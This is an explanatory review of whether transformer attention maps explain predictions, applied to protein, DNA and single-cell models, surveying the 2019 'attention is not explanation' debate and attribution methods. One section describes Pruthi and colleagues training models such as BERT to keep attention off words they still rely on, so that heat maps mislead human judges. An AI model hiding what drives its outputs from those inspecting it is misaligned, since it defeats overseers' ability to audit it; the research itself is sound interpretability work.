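# Attention maps as explanations of model predictions in science: what attention weights do and do not reveal

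## What is an attention map, and what would it have to show to explain a prediction?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of its input, such as the amino acids of a protein or the words of a sentence. It builds a representation of each token partly from the tokens around it. For every pair of tokens, it computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one token's content enters the other's representation. An attention map is the table of these weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. Biologists have since trained transformers on proteins, DNA and measurements of gene activity in single cells, and many of them read the maps as a record of why a model made a prediction, or of which parts of a molecule interact.

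Researchers have hoped that attention maps might explain predictions since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues listed more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention, and showed maps that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The maps are easy to extract and look like explanations. Whether they are explanations depends on what the weights do inside the network and on what the person seeking an explanation wants to know.

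Researchers usually need to know why a model makes a prediction, although a laboratory that screens thousands of protein variants for one that tolerates heat may not care why a model ranks them as it does. If a model predicts which stretches of DNA switch a gene on, for example, a biologist wants to know which bases the prediction rests on, because those bases suggest a hypothesis about the mechanism and are the obvious ones to edit first in an experiment. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, recall an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow behind them. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, warn that DNA models may similarly pick up biases in GC content, the share of G and C bases in a sequence, that happen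 to run through the training data.

### How one head works

The network computes attention in units called heads. Each head receives every token as a vector, a list of numbers. At the bottom of the network, this vector encodes only which token it is and where it stands in the sequence. The head multiplies the vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It uses the queries and keys to match tokens with one another, and the values are the content it passes between them.

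To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, its own included. The dot product is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. The head divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

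$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a token's scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for this token is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. The three weights form one row of the attention map.

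Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights, so a weight only measures how a token scored relative to the rest of the sequence. The weights in each row also have to sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. This is part of the reason why some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention but contribute little.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in their model, scores without the division would typically range from about −8 to 8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Training would then slow down because small changes to the matrices would barely change the output.

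*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows, by rewriting the attention equations, that the queries and keys alone determine which tokens a head takes information from. The value matrix and a further output matrix determine what information the head takes and how it changes the receiving token. An attention map records only the part determined by the queries and keys. If a head's value matrix were set to zero, its map for the same input would be unchanged, even though the head would contribute nothing.

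### Heads, layers and the rest of the network

A transformer network stacks many layers, each of which runs several heads in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and therefore produces its own map. The original model's encoder, the half that processes the input sentence, had 6 layers of 8 heads, so it produced 48 maps for every input. For a protein of 300 amino acids, each map would contain 90,000 weights, and the full set would contain about 4.3 million. Many later models have more layers and more heads.

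There are too many maps to inspect one by one, so researchers often average them over heads, layers or both. But the average can show a pattern that no head has. If two heads give three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, their average is 0.475, 0.05, 0.475. Averaging also hides specialized heads. Bulloni and colleagues describe a head in TAPE, a protein language model, that places 64% of its attention on sites where the cell chemically modifies the finished protein, against a background rate of 0.8%. If the other 47 heads in an average of 48 stayed at the background rate, the average would be about 2%, and the specialized head would be easy to miss. Picking out single heads carries the opposite risk, because among hundreds of maps a few will resemble almost any pattern by chance.

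Averaging over layers raises a further difficulty, because "token 85" stands for different things in different layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the first layer, the vector at position 85 already contains information from other positions. A large weight on position 85 in the tenth layer is therefore a weight on all the information accumulated there, which may have little to do with the amino acid at position 85.

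Attention is also only part of what a layer does. A feed-forward block follows the heads and processes each position separately. In the original model, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512. The block moves nothing between tokens, so that layer's maps do not show its effect, although it can change how a token's vector affects the prediction. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the model's final scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding, all multiplied by the matrix that produces the output. The attention weights are factors only in the terms for the heads.

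### What the tokens are and how the models learn

What a row of the map stands for depends on how the model divides up its input. In most protein models each amino acid is a token, so a weight links two positions in the chain. DNA leaves more room for choice, and Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, review the options:

| Token | Example | What one weight links |
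|---|---|---|
| Overlapping k-mer: a window of k bases that advances one base at a time | DNABERT, k from 3 to 6 | Two windows; neighbouring windows share most of their bases |
| Non-overlapping k-mer | Nucleotide Transformer, k = 6 | Two blocks of six bases |
| Byte pair: a frequent string of bases, of variable length | DNABERT-2, GENA-LM | Two strings of different lengths |
| Genetic variant: a site where people differ | SNVformer | Two variant sites, without the DNA between them |

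With overlapping windows of six bases, almost every base belongs to six tokens and has no single attention weight of its own, so a researcher has to decide how to combine the six tokens' weights. With non-overlapping blocks of six, the map cannot resolve anything smaller than a block, which matters when the question is about a single-base mutation.

In models of single cells, the token is typically a gene. A cell's genes have no reading order, so researchers have to give the model their activity in some other way, for instance by sorting the genes from most to least active or by adding a code for activity level to each gene's vector. An attention weight links two genes in one cell, so it is easy to read as a sign that one regulates the other.

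Most of these models first learn from unlabelled data by filling in gaps. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides some of the tokens (about 15% for DNABERT), and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. ESM-1b, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters, learned this way from tens of millions of sequences. A causal language model instead predicts each token from the ones before it. To prevent it from using later tokens, its heads set those tokens' scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so half of every map is empty. Researchers often then fine-tune the model on a smaller labelled dataset, such as DNA sequences labelled by whether they act as promoters.

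Both tasks reward correct predictions of tokens. A model that has learned binding motifs and splice signals can predict a masked base more accurately, so there is good reason to expect biological information somewhere in the network. But the training does not reward the model for producing attention maps that a biologist can interpret.

### A single attention layer before the output

Many models of tissue images use attention differently. One network turns each small patch of the image into a vector, then a single attention layer assigns each patch a weight and passes the weighted sum of the vectors to a classifier. This gives one list of weights per image, with no table of pairs and no stack of layers. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the dispute over attention as explanation, which began in 2019, was mostly about text classifiers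 of this design.

A weight applied one step before the output is in some respects easier to interpret than one in the middle of a transformer. But it has no sign, so a patch with a weight of 0.5 may have pushed the classifier towards the diagnosis or away from it. The vectors being weighted may also already be mixed. In the text classifiers, they come from a network that processes the whole sentence in both directions, so the vector for one word also contains information about the others. Results for attention just before the output may not hold for attention inside a transformer, and "the attention" in a biology paper can mean either.

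### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they are unrelated to what the model relied on.

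This confusion arises easily in biology. A map that highlights a known binding site looks right to a biochemist because it matches what the biochemist expects, but the match doesn't show that the model used the site to make its prediction. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input mattered. Erasing the parts that the map marks as important should change the prediction, and erasing the rest should mostly leave it unchanged.

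They also think that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which researchers rely on indirect measures whose results vary with the task and the model.

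Rizzo and colleagues distinguish evidence from its interpretation. Attention weights are evidence, because they are numbers that occur in the model's computation. The claim that a token with a large weight was important for the output is an interpretation of that evidence. It is a hypothesis about the rest of the network, and it can be false even if every number in the map is correct. They hold that experiments have already disproved this interpretation, but the debate since 2019 has not settled that.

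### One contact, three claims

In a hypothetical protein, a positively charged lysine at position 30 and a negatively charged glutamate at position 85 are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. Biologists call such a pair a contact, usually using a cutoff of 8 angstroms. A protein language model receives the sequence with position 30 masked and correctly predicts lysine. In one of its attention heads, the attention weight from position 30 to position 85 is 0.4. A paper about this model might make any of three claims.

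The information claim is that attention weights correlate with contacts. Supporting it requires many proteins, rather than one pair of amino acids, and a comparison with chance. The evidence of this kind is good. Bulloni and colleagues report that up to 63% of the high-confidence weights in protein models link amino acids that are close together in the folded structure, against 1.3% expected by chance. The pattern probably comes from evolution. When one amino acid in a contact mutates, the other often changes too, and a model that fills in gaps across millions of sequences can use this regularity.

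The dependence claim is that changing the glutamate at position 85, or blocking attention to it, would change the prediction of lysine. The 63% figure does not establish this. Bulloni and colleagues note that a correlation with contacts does not prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions. The model might have predicted the lysine from the amino acids next to it, or another head might carry the same information. Testing the claim requires changing the input or the network and running the model again.

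The biological claim is that the contact does something in the organism, such as holding the fold together. To test this in the laboratory, one can replace the glutamate and measure whether the protein still folds, then swap both charges and see whether stability returns. Showing that the model depends on position 85 does not establish the claim, since lysine and glutamate might occur together only because a family of related proteins inherited both from a common ancestor. Conversely, a contact can be vital to the protein without contributing to the prediction. Farooq and colleagues call an attribution, however faithful to the model, "a hypothesis about biology, not evidence of it".

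The difference between the last two claims can change which method to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features. When a model is used to approve loans, applicants want to know which features it uses, because its output determines whether they get the money. The version that varies each feature independently of the others was better at finding changes that would alter the decision. With a sparse linear model of biological data, the aim was to discover the true underlying features, and the version that respects correlations between features found more of the true ones. Features in biological data are usually correlated, so scientists have to decide which of the two claims they want to make before choosing a method.

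### Two ways to measure importance

Testing the dependence claim requires experiments on the model, of which there are two basic kinds. The more direct is to remove or alter part of the input and watch the output, which researchers call leave-one-out, occlusion or erasure. If the model gives lysine a probability of 0.80 with the glutamate in place and 0.35 with position 85 masked, the importance of position 85 is the difference, 0.45. Scoring every position in a sequence of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. In biology the usual form is *in silico* mutagenesis, which replaces each base or amino acid in turn with every alternative. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 such mutants. Farooq and colleagues consider this method the closest match to what an experimenter means by the effect of a variant, though computationally demanding at the scale of a genome.

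Erasure has two well-known weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova note that a sequence with a piece removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the input is unusual rather than because the missing piece mattered. Also, when two positions carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing, even if the model uses both.

The alternative is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each number in the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute it for all tokens. A steep slope means that the output is sensitive to a small change in that input, but the input may still have contributed little to the result. For example, if a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 5, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, yet the whole output of 5 comes from b. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 for a and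 5 for b, which is why many researchers prefer the product.

Gradients are misleading when the output is close to its ceiling, because the slope is then nearly flat even for the inputs that produced that output. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, but the scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that gradient scores describe associations relative to such a baseline, and are causal effects only under assumptions about the data that authors rarely state.

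Both approaches have faults, but they account for the whole computation from input to output, including the feed-forward blocks, while an attention weight reflects only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova therefore conclude that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered for a prediction has no compelling reason to use attention. They argue only against the dependence claim. They allow for studying what the heads do, and their argument doesn't count against using the maps to look for contacts.

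## What did the experiments on "attention is not explanation" find?

Attention heat maps were already common in language-processing papers when researchers began to test, in 2019, whether the highlighted words had much to do with the predictions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) treats these tests as a second stage in the method's history, after its adoption.

Most of the models in the dispute were text classifiers with a single attention layer just before the output, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. The vectors that this layer weights, called hidden states, come from a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, which produces one for each word. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

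$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where h_t is the hidden state of word t, α_t is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector and σ turns any number into a probability. Each hidden state therefore has a score s_t for the answer "yes", and attention averages the scores. If the scores are all alike, the weights make no difference.

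### Attention against other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both claims on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and reading-comprehension questions.

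In its first test, "Attention is not explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. The table gives the average τ for eight of the datasets, with a separate value for each class in yes-or-no classification tasks. The model in the last column has no recurrent network, so each weighted vector depends on only one word.

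| Task | Average length in words | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
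| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes, from discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia, from discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

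With a recurrent network, the agreement is weak on every dataset and close to zero on 20 Newsgroups. It is statistically significant for nearly every film review but for only about 59% of the SST sentences, mostly because a weak correlation is easier to detect in a 179-word review than in a 19-word sentence.

Jain and Wallace accept that τ could be lower because most words in a long text are irrelevant and ranked in arbitrary order. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other better than leave-one-out agreed with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Jain and Wallace could not rule out that attention picks the same top few words as the other measures and differs only in how it ranks the rest.

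The last column shows that agreement rises to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks once the recurrent network is removed. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network weakens the agreement because it lets every word influence every hidden state. The attention weights apply to these hidden states, but a heat map displays them on words. The method also matters, because they held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so the gradients leave out any effect that a word has by changing the weights.

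### Different weights, same prediction

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained model and kept its hidden states fixed. They first shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even though one word had held a large share of the attention.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on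 "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search moved the attention to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. If a heat map highlighting "waste" explains the prediction, one highlighting "was" seems to explain it equally well.

The formula above shows how this can happen. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average score of about −4.6. If the recurrent network has spread information about the reviewer's disgust through the whole sentence, so that every hidden state has a score near −4.6, then any set of weights gives a probability of about 0.01. Even when the scores differ, many sets of weights can give the same prediction, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights, and the search only has to keep their sum at 1 and the predicted probability unchanged.

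The results were different for the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries clearly indicate diabetes, so moving attention away from them lowers the prediction. When the model predicted no diabetes, the weights could be changed almost arbitrarily with little effect on the output, presumably because no particular word shows the absence of a disease.

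### Taking out the most attended items

In independent work, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states, rather than the words, by their effect on the output. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1. For example, if three hidden states have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and that alone might change the output.

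These experiments used four large datasets, one of questions to sort by topic and three of reviews to sort by rating, each with five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words of a document. Others had one layer over the words of each sentence and a second over the sentences, and for these models the experiments tested only the second layer.

Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, so the weights are not arbitrary. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of documents kept their predicted class both when the top-weighted sentence was removed and when a random one was, although a typical document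 had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy explains part of this. If several sentences of a question are about sports, any one of them is enough to classify it.

To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and with ranking by gradient (the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight). Attention did better than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of gradient and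 attention usually did slightly better still.

The test favored gradients over attention. The gradient estimates how much the winning class's score falls when a weight shrinks, which is nearly what the test measures. Attention weights have no sign, so an item can receive a large weight because it is evidence against the winning class, and removing it makes the decision firmer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge as a limitation that their test counts only influence on the winning class. The result still matters to anyone who reads a heat map as a list of reasons for a decision, because that reader wants the items that support the decision.

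Recurrent models with attention over words often changed their predicted class only after most of a document's words were removed, whichever ranking was used, and these documents were usually hundreds of words long. Convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with the two words on either side, needed far fewer removals. Models with no encoder needed fewer still, and in those models attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the last column of the table above. Attention in these classifiers is a fair guide to importance when each vector still represents one word, and it gets worse as the encoder mixes in more information from other words.

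### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative weights. It argued first that a network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any model would produce those weights. It also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so the original weights aren't a false account of how the model reached its prediction just because other weights lead to the same one.

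In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter did not contest the correlation results and called that part of the work "convincing". This is easy to miss when the exchange is retold as a rebuttal.

"Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the search for alternative weights with four tests, run on the yes-or-no tasks. The simplest checks whether a model needs attention at all, by retraining each classifier with the attention weights frozen at equal values and comparing its F1 score with the original's. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

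| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learning where to attend improves the model's score on AG News by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that shuffling the weights on such a dataset provides no evidence against attention as explanation, because the model does not need learned attention there. They dropped both news datasets from their other tests. This is a good reason to discount part of the earlier evidence, but a heat map for a news classifier is still as uninformative as Jain and Wallace said it was.

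Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested how much the weights vary by chance, training each model eight times from different random starting points. The weights hardly changed on SST but changed a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that Jain and Wallace's divergent weights for those summaries are less remarkable than they look. The variation also weakens the case for attention maps as explanations, because if retraining the same model on the same data yields equally good predictions and a different map, the map depends partly on the random starting point.

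In a further test, they gave the weights to a much simpler model that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and trained it with those weights imposed. If the LSTM's weights pick out words that matter, they should help. The fourth test supplied the competition. It trained a new LSTM to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. This adversary is a real model that computes its own weights, so it answers their first objection. The F1 scores of the simple model were:

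| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked poorly on three of the tasks, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anemia, to a data set skewed towards positive cases and a handful of telltale words in each summary. The adversary could not move its attention as far from the original on that task, so its weights remained useful.

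Part of the drop to 0.503 in the diabetes comparison may come from using a worse model, because the adversary that supplied those weights itself had an F1 score of only 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. The IMDB adversary is the better example because it still scored 0.905.

### What do alternative weights prove?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models support Jain and Wallace on one point. On each of the four datasets, they found a model whose attention was far from the original's (an average divergence above 0.4) but whose F1 score was within about 0.01 of the original's. They grant that this should concern anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Moving attention even further reduced F1 more where attention mattered more to performance. When the two sets of weights barely overlapped, F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.888 on IMDB, but from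 0.775 to about 0.64 on diabetes.

The IMDB adversary classified reviews well with weights that misled the simple model, probably because its recurrent network had carried the useful information to whichever hidden states it attended to. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports this explanation. In its experiments, adversarial training of a similar recurrent classifier barely lowered the correlation between the attention weights and mutual information, which measures how much each hidden state reveals about the output. The adversary still attended to informative hidden states, but the words at those positions were no longer the informative ones.

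The test with the simple model supports an information claim, namely that the weights of a normally trained LSTM tend to fall on words that are useful for the task. This is a substantial finding because nothing in the training forced it. But a dependence claim concerns one model and one prediction, and the adversary shows that a model can be accurate and compute its attention in the ordinary way while its map points to the wrong words.

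Their objection that the weights are not free-standing counts against treating the weights from Jain and Wallace's search as rival explanations, because the model would never have produced them. It counts less against the shuffling experiment. Biologists learn from knocking out a gene even if no wild animal lacks it, and an intervention on a network can be informative for the same reason. If the output stays the same however the weights are shuffled, it did not depend on how attention was distributed in that text. The word "waste" could still have been important, since its influence may have reached the classifier through every hidden state at once. According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues go further and argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all, because nobody can change attention in a deep network while keeping everything else constant.

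The point about several valid explanations holds when a text contains redundant evidence. A review that calls a film both "dull" and "a waste" may have two sufficient explanations, and a map that highlights either would be correct. Jain and Wallace concede this, though they would prefer a model to highlight both. The point is less helpful for "was", which nobody would accept as a reason to call a review negative. A map that highlights "was" can be accurate about the hidden state at that position but mislead readers who take it to be about the word itself.

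### Hiding a feature from the map

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went a step further than the adversaries and trained models to keep their attention off particular words that they were using. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

Here, I is the set of words to hide and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if the hidden words receive half of the attention and 4.6λ if they receive 99%.

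They chose tasks in which they knew the hidden words mattered. In one, the label was the gender of the person in a biography, taken directly from the pronouns. Another was to judge the sentiment of a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, and the words to hide were the whole review. The models included BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. In BERT, they tracked the attention from the token used for classification.

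| Task for BERT | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy with them | Accuracy with them, attention hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words hidden) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns hidden) | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of a review (review hidden) | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.7% |

In the ordinary models, at least one head put more than 96% of its attention on the words in question. After the extra training, every head put less than 0.01% there, and accuracy barely changed. The models must still have been using the words, because accuracy would have dropped otherwise.

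Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that smaller models did this. LSTMs passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still got more than 99% of the genders right. A model without an encoder could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. During training, it had instead learned to make the vectors of the hidden words much longer, so that they still contributed enough when multiplied by small weights.

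They also showed the physician-or-surgeon maps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention. They never said yes when the attention had been manipulated, although the model still relied on gender, and they rated the manipulated maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). The sample was only three people, but they almost always agreed.

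Nobody trains a protein model with such a penalty, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often ordinary attention is misleading. But they do show that a model can use an input even when its attention weight is small. A researcher who wants to show that a model did not pick up a sample's batch or hospital therefore cannot rely on low attention alone and needs another test.

Hiding was harder in English-to-German translation. A model with normal attention had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, of 24.4. Reducing the attention on the corresponding source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6. Equal attention weights gave 18.5, and no attention gave 14.9. Bastings and Filippova also note that random attention weights barely affect text classifiers, and warn that findings from classifiers may not carry over to tasks that depend more on attention.

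### Is agreement with other methods a fair standard?

The correlations were the one part of Jain and Wallace's case that nobody disputed in 2019. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, challenged the premise behind them. They compared five attribution methods with attention and with one another. Two of the methods were integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the real input with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two methods to approximate Shapley values. The fifth, LIME, removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

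They ran the comparison on an LSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT they combined the weights of all layers into one score per word with a procedure called attention rollout. The average values of Kendall's τ for the two sentiment datasets were:

| Methods compared | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
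| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On DistilBERT, hardly any two methods agree. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, rank the words almost independently. The only moderate correlations, of about 0.4 to 0.6, are between methods that share most of their code. If low agreement counts against attention on this model, it counts against every other method too. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods.

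They add that τ is a strict measure. In one example from SST, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically" and the heat maps looked similar, but the average τ was 0.01 because the methods ranked the unimportant words differently. They also doubt that there is a single correct ranking. If two words contradict each other, it is hard to say which matters more.

Their results weaken the original finding less than their conclusion suggests. On the LSTM sentiment models, the setting Jain and Wallace had studied, the other methods agree well with one another but not with attention. LIME and integrated gradients compute their scores in quite different ways, so their agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of shared code. Attention's disagreement with them is therefore fair evidence against it on those models. The other methods agree less with one another on the LSTM's sentence-pair tasks,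 where agreement between LIME and integrated gradients ranges from 0.21 to 0.33. On the transformer, agreement with the other methods fails as a standard for judging attention.

Neely and colleagues suggest instead trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness. For future work, they have a more promising idea, which is to construct data for which the correct ranking is known and see which methods recover it. Pruthi and colleagues' tasks already roughly do this, since the label depends on words the researchers chose.

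Bastings and Filippova argue from the same comparisons that researchers who check attention against gradients already treat gradients as the better measure, and could use them instead. The usual reason for using attention is convenience, but they don't find it persuasive because a gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework. They also cite work by Ding and colleagues in which attribution methods aligned words better than attention did even in translation, where attention maps first became popular as a picture of which words correspond.

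Bastings and Filippova put the burden of proof in the right place, but they don't endorse a particular attribution method, and they acknowledge that some give unreliable results. The advice to "use gradients" is not specific enough for a transformer like DistilBERT, where integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produce nearly unrelated rankings. Methods disagree on DNA models too. Attention may still be useful for other purposes. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which highlights from attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

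### Large transformers

Most of the experiments that Rizzo and colleagues consider decisive used models with one attention layer. Neither their conclusion nor Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention necessarily applies to a large transformer, where the residual stream carries information past every attention layer. A claim about attention in such a model can be tested only if it specifies which heads, tokens and outputs it covers.

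Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested a claim of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 28 layers. Rana asked why the model sometimes uses a word that the prompt has forbidden, such as answering "Paris" when told to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". An obvious guess is that the model attends to the forbidden word in the instruction but not enough to the words "do not". Rana measured attention to both at the position just before the answer, for 2,500 prompts.

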